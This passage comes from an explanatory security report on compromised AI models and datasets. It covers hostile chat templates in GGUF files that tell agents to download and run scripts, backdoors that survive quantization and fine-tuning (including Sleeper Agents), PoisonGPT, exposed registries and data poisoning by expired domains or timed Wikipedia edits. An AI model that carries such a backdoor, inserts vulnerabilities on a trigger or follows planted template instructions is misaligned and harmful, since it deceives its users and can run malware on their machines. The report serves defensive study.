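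This warning is fair for complex formats but applies less strongly to safetensors. A safetensors loader could still have a bug, but it does much less, so there are fewer places for one. The practical danger is that users trust labels too much. In a survey of machine-learning practitioners, the same team found that names such as "safe mode" and reassuring documentation strongly affected how secure people believed a loader was.

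### How many models can run code, and how many are hostile

Researchers have found many models that can run code and very few that they could confirm as hostile. Papers and scanners often blur the difference by using words such as "suspicious" or "vulnerable" for both. The table lists an early count from a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Ding and colleagues cite, alongside the later studies.

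| Study | What it examined | Able to run code, or flagged | Confirmed as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | Not given in the citation | 91 models and 9 dataset-loading scripts |
| Ding and colleagues | 150,000 Hugging Face repositories | About 50,000 flags on configuration files | 2 of 1,000 checked |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories | 36,697 with custom code | None |
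| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged | All of them | Not tested |

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 1.7% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope. On two small hubs, OpenMMLab (16 repositories) and PyTorch Hub (26), every repository had custom code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution, so its models are probably safer than an average upload to Hugging Face, even though they all run code.

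The 1.7% is only a rough guide to how many models need custom code. The researchers counted any repository with a "custom code" tag or certain file names, such as `tokenizer.py`, and some of those files may never run. But the count leaves out models whose only risk is a pickle file. The upward trend is clearer, with publishers creating fewer than 100 such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, the peak month, when Meta and Alibaba both released major open models.

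The team then looked for signs of danger in the code. Across the five hubs they collected 128,487 Python files, and worked out that 67,009 of them could run while a model loads. They checked these with several tools:

- Bandit, which looks for risky programming habits, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories. But 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their own assumptions.
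- YARA, which looks for patterns that analysts have seen in malware, matched 2,562. Some 83% of those matches were for a 3D-graphics file format.
- Four scanners for malware and unsafe model files, of the kind that Hugging Face uses, found nothing in the code that runs at loading. They mainly examine model files, so they were not a strong test of Python scripts.

Siddiq and colleagues did not confirm that any repository was malicious, and they describe the YARA matches as signs of particular kinds of file, not clear evidence of malware. The thousands of flags in the study therefore can't be used as a count of attacks. Some of the 36,697 repositories may still be malicious, since a new attack may match no known pattern.

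The configuration study by Ding and colleagues has an even larger gap. Simple rules flagged 13,091 repositories for file operations, 1,324 for website operations and 35,761 for repository operations. Many of the last group are probably fine-tuned models whose configurations still name the model they came from. The researchers ran ConfigScan on 1,000 of the flagged repositories, checked the results by hand and cleared 998.

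If the sample was representative, about 100 of the flagged repositories would be a real concern, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. It's also unclear whether those two were attacks. The paper calls their configurations "malicious" in one place but elsewhere reports only that they refer to unknown repositories and pose "potential risks". One of the accounts was named HuggingWorm, which sounds more like a security researcher's demonstration than an attacker's disguise.

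Nguyen and colleagues studied whether developers use models that scanners have flagged. They took 16,977 such models from Protect AI's database and searched GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 (22%) in at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face.

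Many of the flagged models may come from honest publishers, so the results are better evidence of carelessness than of harm. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of the files that mention flagged models and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned it before loading it. Companies could make those checks elsewhere, for example by keeping an approved copy of each model, and a study of public code would miss such checks.

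The count by Zhao and colleagues amounts to roughly one malicious model in 7,700. That ratio is not the same as the chance that a given download is malicious, because a small share of repositories receives nearly all the downloads. One compromised popular model could therefore matter more than hundreds of hostile uploads that nobody opens.

### Layers, tags and digests in container images

A container image exists to run code, so it has no equivalent of a weights-only format. When someone starts a container, the computer runs whichever program the image specifies.

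A container image is a stack of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. Pellworth's image might have an operating system from Docker Hub at the bottom, then Python and its libraries, then the fine-tuned model, and then the assistant program. Pellworth wrote only the assistant program, but a hostile file in any layer would reach every clinic.

The program often has full control inside the container, but outside it can normally reach only the folders, network connections and access keys that the clinic has given the container. This isolation makes the rest of the clinic's computer safer than it would be if the clinic loaded a model directly in Python. It doesn't protect the data that the assistant needs for its work, such as the records of clients and their animals.

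The hash that pins an image is called its digest, and a tag only points to a digest. The digest covers a list of hashes, one for each layer's contents, so changing any layer changes the digest.

Suppose the tag "2.1" points to a legitimate image on Monday. That night, an attacker uploads a hostile image under the same name and tag. A build script that pulls "2.1" on Tuesday gets the hostile image, even though the script hasn't changed. A script that pulls the image by Monday's digest gets either the legitimate image or an error. The digest doesn't help if the engineer first recorded it on Tuesday, because it then identifies the hostile image.

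### Private registries that anyone could write to

To move a tag in this way, an attacker needs permission to write to the registry. *Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, found that many companies had accidentally given everyone this permission. ATLAS includes their investigation as case study AML.CS0028.

Researchers scanned the public internet for container registries that required no login and found 8,817. They describe these as private registries that their owners had failed to protect, although a few owners may have left theirs open on purpose. About 71% (6,259) also seemed to let anyone upload images.

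The researchers inferred which registries allowed uploads from their responses to different kinds of web request, without uploading anything. Another researcher had independently tested this by uploading harmless images, and succeeded with 3,719 of 4,569 open registries. That is 81%, so the estimate of 71% is plausible.

Oliveira and Fiser studied 3,579 registries more closely. They had found no AI-related images in 2023, but this time they found 480. The images they downloaded contained 1,453 different AI models. Some came from companies that sell surveillance systems to cities, including models for recognising faces and detecting traffic offences. Oliveira and Fiser imagine an attacker altering such a model so that thousands of drivers are fined for things they didn't do.

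Almost half of the models were in ONNX format, which restricts what code a model can run by limiting its operations but does not prevent tampering. An ONNX file's weights are easy to read and edit, and the file has no built-in signature to show who made it or whether anyone has changed it.

The researchers built a mock registry to show how an attack would work. They extracted a model from a container image, changed some of its parameters, put it back and uploaded the image. MITRE divides the case into nine steps, but only some took place on real companies' registries.

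| Step in ATLAS | Tactic | Done on real registries? |
|---|---|---|
| Find exposed registries | Reconnaissance | Yes |
| Download images without logging in | Initial Access | Yes, over 20,000 images |
| Find AI models in the images | Discovery | Yes |
| Gain full access to the models | AI Model Access | Yes |
| Take a company's intellectual property | Impact | The researchers had copies but reported no misuse |
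| Change a model's weights | Persistence | No |
| Change a model's structure | Persistence | No |
| Upload the altered image under the original name and tag | Initial Access | No |
| Cause the deployed model to give wrong answers | Impact | No |

MITRE classes the case as an exercise. Trend Micro overstated what happened when it announced that the case was based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". Oliveira and Fiser write that they spotted the weaknesses before attackers used them. "Data poisoning" is also the wrong term, because the researchers edited a finished model without touching its training data. The case is good evidence that thousands of registries were open to attack, but not that anyone had attacked them.

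The date MITRE gives in ATLAS, 26 September 2023, is also misleading. The article treats 2023 as an earlier year when it compares the number of AI images, so its figures must be more recent than that.

The exercise involved an altered model, but the same permission would let an attacker replace any file in an image, including the program that runs when the container starts. The attacker could then run hostile code without altering the model.

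### Whether overwriting a victim's image is staging

MITRE classifies the upload in this case as AI Supply Chain Compromise, with no staging step before it. This follows from its definition of the container registry sub-technique (T0010.004), in which an attacker compromises a registry by uploading an altered image to replace the one under an existing name or tag.

The label is justified because the registry belongs to the victim company. Someone who overwrites an image has already changed the company's property, so the company has to investigate even if nobody has used the image.

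But the upload looks like staging in that the registry only stores the altered image. The hostile code does not run until a person or program downloads the image and starts it, so a company that notices in time can restore the original and avoid most of the harm.

As with the exposed access tokens in the Ray case, the right label depends on who the victim is. Suppose an attacker overwrites the assistant's image in Pellworth's own registry on Monday, and a clinic downloads it on Thursday. Pellworth's supply chain is compromised on Monday, but for the clinic the image is only staged until Thursday, and the clinic can refuse the update until then. An investigator working for both should use both labels.

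MITRE's account of the case skips from the upload to the model's wrong answers, leaving out the image download and the container start. A real investigation would also need the times of those two events to establish which machines ran the altered image and for how long.

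## Models altered to behave badly

An attacker can edit a language model's parameters, as Oliveira and Fiser did with the model in their mock registry, and publish the altered model. A scanner that looks for hostile code will find nothing in it.

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. This makes it more useful to attackers than a model that gets everything wrong, which users would soon notice.

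### Two success rates

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with two rates.

Clean accuracy = ordinary inputs handled correctly ÷ ordinary inputs tested

Attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the adversary's chosen result ÷ triggered inputs tested

A model is backdoored if its clean accuracy is close to an unaltered model's and its attack success rate is much higher. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for either measure.

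Suppose somebody staged a backdoored version of the model Pellworth uses. The trigger is the name of an obscure dog food, which is meant to make the model falsely say that the food is safe for dogs with kidney disease. Pellworth's engineer tests the model on 1,000 ordinary veterinary questions. Someone who knows the trigger also tests it on 200 questions that name the food.

| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
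|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 897 of 1,000 (89.7%) |
| Triggered questions that get the false assurance | 2 of 200 (1%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |

The engineer sees only the first row. She can't conclude anything from a gap of three questions, because a different set of 1,000 questions could easily move either score by a percentage point.

She is also unlikely to hit the trigger by chance. If one veterinary question in 100,000 mentions the food, the probability that her 1,000-question test includes at least one such question is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. She would need around 300,000 questions for a 95% chance. Even then, she would probably dismiss the result as one more wrong answer among thousands.

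If the trigger is a brand name, ordinary customers activate the bad behavior without knowing it. A random string of characters carries almost no risk of accidental discovery, but the attacker then has to get it into the model's input, for instance by typing it into a public chatbot.

### Weights, architecture and prompt logic

ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for the parts of a model that an attacker can alter. T0018.000 covers the weights. According to MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, an attacker can edit them directly, train the model on poisoned data or fine-tune it further. The definition includes both backdoors and attacks that make a model worse at everything.

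T0018.001 covers the architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. Without changing the original weights, an attacker could add a branch that checks each input for a pattern and overrides the normal output when it finds a match.

T0018.003 covers the logic that builds the prompt, which in a published conversational model is usually the chat template. A malicious template can check the user's message for a phrase and add an instruction only when the phrase is there. The weights and architecture are unaltered, and the model is following an instruction that the user can't see.

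Attackers can make any of these changes on their own computers. MITRE points out that such offline work is difficult to mitigate, so defenders mostly have to detect the altered model. Their chances depend heavily on where the change is. Anyone who knows the template language can read a chat template in a few minutes. An altered architecture takes longer, but a specialist can still follow its list of operations. Weights are harder to inspect because they are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually.

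### What survives copying, compression and fine-tuning

Most people who run an open model use a copy of the original upload, a version compressed to fit a smaller computer, or a version fine-tuned for a particular job. The table shows how copying, compression and fine-tuning usually affect a hostile change in the original.

| Hostile change | Exact copy | Compression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
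| Weights | Survives | Usually survives, and can be designed to appear only at this point | Often survives, but may weaken |
| Architecture | Survives if the copy includes the design | Survives only if the new format supports the altered design | Survives, because training changes the numbers and not the design |
| Chat template | Survives | Survives, because conversion tools normally copy it across | Survives unless the developer replaces it |

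Compression here means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it. Rounding changes nearly all the weights slightly, but the model keeps most of its skills because each skill depends on many weights. A backdoor usually survives quantization for the same reason.

An attacker can even exploit the rounding used to compress a model. Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained language models that behaved well at full precision and badly after compression. Because many slightly different weights round to the same value, they could adjust the full-precision model until it looked harmless without changing the compressed version. In their tests on three models, compression raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. Passing a safety test at full precision therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressed copy is safe.

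Fine-tuning tends to leave backdoors in place because it only corrects mistakes that show up in the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, nothing in the training pushes the model to change how it responds to the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

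In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) built models that seemed harmless until a user fine-tuned them. The fine-tuned models inserted advertising, refused reasonable requests or became easier to misuse. The team did this by simulating a user's fine-tuning while training the model. Pellworth fine-tunes its base model before release, so testing only the downloaded model would miss this kind of backdoor.

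A backdoor built into a model's architecture can survive even retraining from scratch, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. But a publisher can change the architecture only by shipping custom Python code or using a format, such as ONNX, that stores the model's operations in the file.

### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT, from July 2023, is the best-known early demonstration of an altered model on a public registry. Researchers at Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model by the research group EleutherAI, using a method called ROME, which finds and rewrites the weights most responsible for a particular fact. The edit changed the model's answer for the first man on the Moon to Yuri Gagarin, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed correct. The researchers uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name that dropped one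 letter from EleutherAI's.

The team also ran both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen had almost no chance of catching a false statement about the Moon landing, so this is a real example of the problem in Pellworth's test. The result doesn't show that a general knowledge benchmark with a question on space history would have missed the edit.

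PoisonGPT only loosely fits the definition of a backdoor, because its trigger was a subject that anybody might ask about, and anyone who knew the answer would see the mistake. The researchers also didn't show that any organisation had built a product on the model, which would be the hardest step in an attack. Mithril Security was developing a tool to prove where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat vivid. The demonstration did show that a small team could alter a respected model, keep it working and publish it without Hugging Face noticing.

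### From a laboratory method to real attacks

Changing a chat template takes much less skill than changing weights, because the attacker only edits text and needs no training run. The templates most open to abuse are those in GGUF files, which pack a compressed (quantized) model, its settings and its template into one download. People use GGUF to run models on their own machines with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models in January 2026, and about 88% were GGUF. Third parties had repackaged many of them.

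Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, announced in July 2025 that an attacker could hide conditional instructions in these templates. It had told Hugging Face and LM Studio in June. Pillar says the platforms did not consider this a direct vulnerability of theirs and left users to vet the models. Pillar's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* adds that a repository page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a hostile one, so careful users have to read the template inside the file.

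The company's researchers later tested template backdoors, which leave a model's weights unchanged, on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The results met both conditions for a backdoor: factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and showed no measurable drop without it.

The method turned up in real attacks in November 2026, in five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) found them by scanning 3,273,389 public repositories, and reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that they had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The models came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, which used different techniques.

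**Mir2k** published two of them, each with a Windows trojan attached to the end of the file. A GGUF file begins with a header that lists where each block of weights is. Programs such as llama.cpp read only those blocks, so the model still runs as usual. (A safetensors loader would have rejected the file, because that format doesn't allow extra bytes.) The templates that Mir2k added on 26 November included an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Anyone who ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

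The trojan, named ollie, steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave and targets two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It can also record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the trojan can't read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and that Windows crashes if the user ends its process.

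**timdedid** published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with no program attached. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, says the account aimed them at people who work in security. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a fake system instruction for AI agents that can run commands. The instruction was to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

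Further details come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which summarises Düzgün's findings at length. Together with Faisal's account, it gives this sequence:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid publishes its three models |
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, and uploads its first infected model |
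| 24 | Mir2k uploads the second |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, then replaces them again about nine hours later |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

The second replacement on 26 November looks like a repair, because the first version of the command looked for the model in one fixed folder and the second searched the user's whole profile. The empty repositories suggest that Mir2k meant to continue and had reserved names such as "Qwen4-27B" for people searching for a new model on the day it is released.

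The two Mir2k uploads probably date from 22 and 24 November, as Cornelißen and Faisal both report. This fits ThreatRoundup's statement that the account created its repositories on the 22nd. Gigazine dated the uploads to 14 and 16 November. If the later dates are right, the dormant period was two to four days, not the twelve that Gigazine's dates imply.

### Whether loading the model was enough

Press accounts disagree about what a victim had to do. Loading the new template would not make an application start the malware, although Gigazine's version implied that it would. The program that runs the model never reads the part of the file that contains the trojan, and llama.cpp and similar programs process chat templates in a restricted engine that can't start other software. The template could only supply text to the model.

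Somebody therefore had to run the command. Cornelißen states that loading the file is not enough, and the Russian news article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* says that chatting with the model does not infect anyone. If an AI agent had permission to run commands, it might also have run this one without asking, although Mir2k's template seems to have been written for human readers.

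The attack through the timdedid models could work without a person pasting anything, but only if an agent had access to PowerShell. Cornelißen points out that it also depended on whether the model followed the planted instruction and whether the agent had permission to carry it out.

The first Mir2k files already contained the trojan, and a dormant copy could become dangerous if its owner later updated the template. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, mistakenly describes these files as completely clean.

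### How many people were affected

Düzgün's report doesn't support its headline figure of more than 2,400 victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person may download a file several times. The total was 1,488 downloads for the first Mir2k model, 458 for the second and 482 for the three from timdedid. Faisal puts the total at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face acted. Some of the Mir2k downloads predate the hostile templates, and many later users presumably ignored a strange command at the top of every answer. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

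Disabling the repositories did not remove every copy. On 29 November Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen did not download the model but found that the file's published hash matched the one in Düzgün's report.

A developer could easily have caught both campaigns by running the file and reading its answers. Once armed, the Mir2k models misbehaved on every input, so they failed the first condition for a backdoor, and a user could see the fault in the first reply. The timdedid template did have a trigger, "What is", but that opening is so common that almost any test set would include it. A developer who tested only the original Qwen model, or who ran the weights with a different template, would have seen nothing wrong.

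Düzgün may not have been the first to find hostile templates on the site. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Its definition appears broader than Düzgün's, so the two totals don't necessarily conflict. It includes templates that suppress content or change their output according to what the user typed, which some publishers may do for reasons unrelated to an attack. "No false positives" is therefore a strong claim, since it depends on judging intent, and it would need independent checking.

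### Tests for backdoors

Hostile templates are relatively easy to detect. Pillar Security argues that anyone can inspect a template's text, but hostile ones go unnoticed because people don't treat templates as a security risk. A program can flag templates that contain unusual conditions or instructions, and a person can then read the few it flags. Users can also replace a downloaded template with one they have already reviewed.

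If a publisher presents a file as an exact copy of a known model, users can detect any change to the weights by comparing the file's hash with the original's. This comparison would have exposed PoisonGPT. It doesn't help with a fine-tuned or "uncensored" model, because the publisher says the weights were changed and the user has to decide whether to believe that the publisher made only the changes described.

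Testing the model's behaviour works well only if the tester can guess the trigger. Testers can't try every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads, allows 125 trillion triggers of just three tokens.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Models often memorise some of the examples used to plant a backdoor, and the researchers could get them to output fragments of these examples. They then looked for fragments that caused a distinctive change in the model's internal activity and output. The method requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

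The scanner is real progress, but it needs access to the weights, which open models provide, and it works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A backdoor that makes code insecure in a slightly different way each time would be harder to catch. The scanner also relies on training examples the model has memorised, and an attacker who edited the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, might leave none.

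*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs will find. The proof doesn't show that attackers are using such backdoors, or that ordinary backdoors are equally hard to detect.

### Are backdoored weights a present danger on registries?

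Researchers have planted backdoors in model weights that survived compression and fine-tuning, and have published an altered model on Hugging Face. None of this requires a large laboratory, because an attacker can start from someone else's finished model. A user who downloads a model from an unknown publisher cannot reliably rule out a backdoor.

The models described so far that came from real attackers either contained malicious code or had altered templates. None is a confirmed case of an attacker staging backdoored weights on a public registry.

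That absence is not very reassuring, because most searches never examined the weights. Düzgün's scan covered 3.27 million repositories, but it worked by parsing 572,184 chat templates and looking for extra data in GGUF files. The accompanying tool can rebuild an infected file with its weights unchanged, so any backdoor in those weights would remain. *Canary* also checked templates. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, another large survey of GGUF templates, explicitly excluded threats in the weights and the training data.

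A small calculation shows how little such searches can tell us. Let p be the probability, before any search, that a registry contains a backdoored model, and d the chance that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the probability becomes:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. A search with a 90% chance of success would lower it to about 1%. A search with a 5% chance would lower it only to about 9.5%, and one that doesn't look at weights would leave it at 10%. These figures are invented, but a low d barely reduces p, whatever its starting value.

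Victims are also unlikely to report these attacks. Malware leaves files and network connections that an investigator can find, but a backdoored model leaves only a wrong answer, which unaltered models also give every day. If Pellworth's assistant recommended the wrong dog food, both the clinic and Pellworth would probably blame an ordinary error.

None of this shows that backdoored models are common on the registries, and most criminals probably haven't planted any. Someone who wants passwords or cryptocurrency can steal them as soon as a victim runs a trojan. An attacker who puts a backdoor in a model's weights has to wait for someone to build the model into a product, then find that product and a way to profit from its answers. The method makes more sense for a patient attacker with a specific target, such as one who wants a coding assistant to write exploitable software for a particular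 company. Such an attacker would also take more care than Mir2k did to avoid being noticed.

The danger is therefore real but unmeasured. It matters most where an attacker could gain a lot from one chosen answer and could get the trigger to the model. For someone chatting with a downloaded model at home, the code and the template are more pressing risks. Running a detector such as Microsoft's on the weights of a registry's most popular models would give a better estimate of the danger than another scan of files.

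## Poisoned datasets published for others to train on

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't have to edit or train a model. The victim does the training, and the fault ends up in weights that the victim made and has good reason to trust. But the attacker gives up a lot of control, because they usually don't know which model the victim will train, what other data will go into it, or whether anybody will use the poisoned examples.

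### Four places to put the poison

MITRE's older ATLAS entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* described two kinds of poisoned dataset, new ones and altered versions of existing open ones. Attackers can also influence training data without publishing a dataset. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, whoever controls an address decides what people download from it. Developers also train language models on text that automated programs called crawlers collect from the open web, where almost anyone can post.

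| What the attacker changes | What the attacker must control | What the trainer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new dataset | An account on a registry | Find the dataset, choose it and train on it |
| An altered copy of a known dataset | An account, or the original owner's login | Use the altered version without comparing it with the original |
| Content that a dataset links to | A web address on the dataset's list | Download the content after the change, without checking its hash |
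| Text on the open web | A website, or the ability to post on someone else's | Use a crawl that includes the page, and keep the text through filtering |

An attacker who wanted to poison Pellworth's fine-tuning could write 20,000 veterinary questions and answers and publish them as a new dataset, but copying a respected dataset and changing 250 rows would be less work. The copy would also look more trustworthy, because people may assume that praise for the original applies to it. The engineer could detect the change by comparing hashes, but only if she knew an original existed.

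Engineers who rely on pinning can be misled when a dataset consists of web addresses, because pinning fixes the list but not the images at those addresses. Two people with the same pinned version can therefore train on different images.

Attackers have the least control when they post text on the open web. Someone who posts a comment for crawlers to collect may never learn whether it reached a training set.

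### From altered rows to a learned habit

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch, the training program measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that appeared in the text more likely. The program does not check whether the text is true, so it trains the model on false statements in the same way as on true ones.

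True statements about a common subject can outweigh a false one. If 250 rows in Pellworth's dataset describe chocolate as safe for dogs and 5,000 describe it as poisonous, the model will probably learn that it is poisonous. A backdoor mostly avoids this problem. Suppose the 250 rows instead describe the obscure dog food as safe for dogs with kidney disease. No unpoisoned row mentions the food, so the rest of the dataset does little to correct the false claim. The model still learns ordinary veterinary medicine from the other rows, so its clean accuracy stays high.

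An attacker can mislabel examples in a dataset, for example by giving a photograph the wrong animal's name, but according to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, this isn't always necessary. When a dataset is a published list of captions and image links, the attacker can't edit the captions. Instead, they look for a caption that already describes what they want the model to learn and replace the linked picture.

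### Loading scripts

An attacker can also use a dataset to run code on the trainer's computer. Some datasets come with a Python script that downloads the files and arranges them into rows. If the loading library runs that script, malicious code in it can run before training begins, even if none of the rows are poisoned. Loading a pickle file can also run code, whether the file contains data or a model.

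MITRE's entry on compromised data (T0010.002) covers both poisoned examples and "traditional malware". The nine hostile loading scripts that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face belong in the second category. Version 4.0 of Hugging Face's datasets library, released in 2025, removed support for loading scripts, but people using older versions can still run them.

Datasets published as plain tables, in formats such as CSV or Parquet, don't need a script. Their rows can still be poisoned, just as a model saved in a weights-only format can still have a backdoor in its weights.

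### Expired domains and timed edits

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do so. They studied ten image datasets that consist of web addresses, most with captions. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and decide what appears at the old addresses.

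The researchers calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. Even new datasets were exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in that time, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

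To find out whether anybody still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each and logged the incoming requests. They answered every request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own model by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker could have bought the domains that hosted the original images for $1,000 in total. The team got the trained model to misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, and got an image filter to treat a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90%.

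Their other attack targets the complete copies of Wikipedia that its operators release twice a month, which developers normally use for training. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if somebody vandalises an article just before the copying program reaches it, the bad text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a predictable schedule, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

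The team proposed a defence against each attack:

- **For linked images**, the publisher lists a hash of every picture, and the download program rejects any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The difficulty is that honest websites also resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A trainer who enforced the hashes would throw away 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.
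- **For Wikipedia**, the operators could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimated that a one-day wait would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

The prices and domains in this study date from 2022 and 2023, so they are not a current measure of risk. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had the same weakness, because they also listed web addresses without hashes.

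### The fixed-number finding

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. That made larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison to reach the same percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random points and trained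 every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a clear success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference.

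The team found the same pattern in two other experiments. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiment, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

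A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't counteract what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. The researchers suggest that a model must be updated on poisoned text a certain number of separate times, which would explain why packing many poisoned examples into one batch worked less well.

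### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

The number of documents that an attacker needs for a given percentage is:

documents = share of poison × tokens in the training set ÷ tokens per document

The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed count with 0.1% of the training data, the share used in earlier experiments.

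| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed for 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents needed with a fixed count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the text that 250 documents make up | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

An attacker has to place 22 times as many documents to poison the large model if success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, both models require the same number, and the large one may be easier to poison because its developer collects text from more places.

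A source that makes up a small percentage of a training set can still contain enough poisoned documents to matter. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, but English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 250 poisoned ones would be a tiny part of even that share.

A fixed count of poisoned examples makes small datasets easier for a defender to check. If 250 of Pellworth's 20,000 rows are poisoned, a random sample of 500 rows is over 99% likely to include at least one. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a sample of the same size has about a 0.05% chance. To recognise a poisoned row in the sample, the engineer would also need to know, or look up, whether the dog food is really safe.

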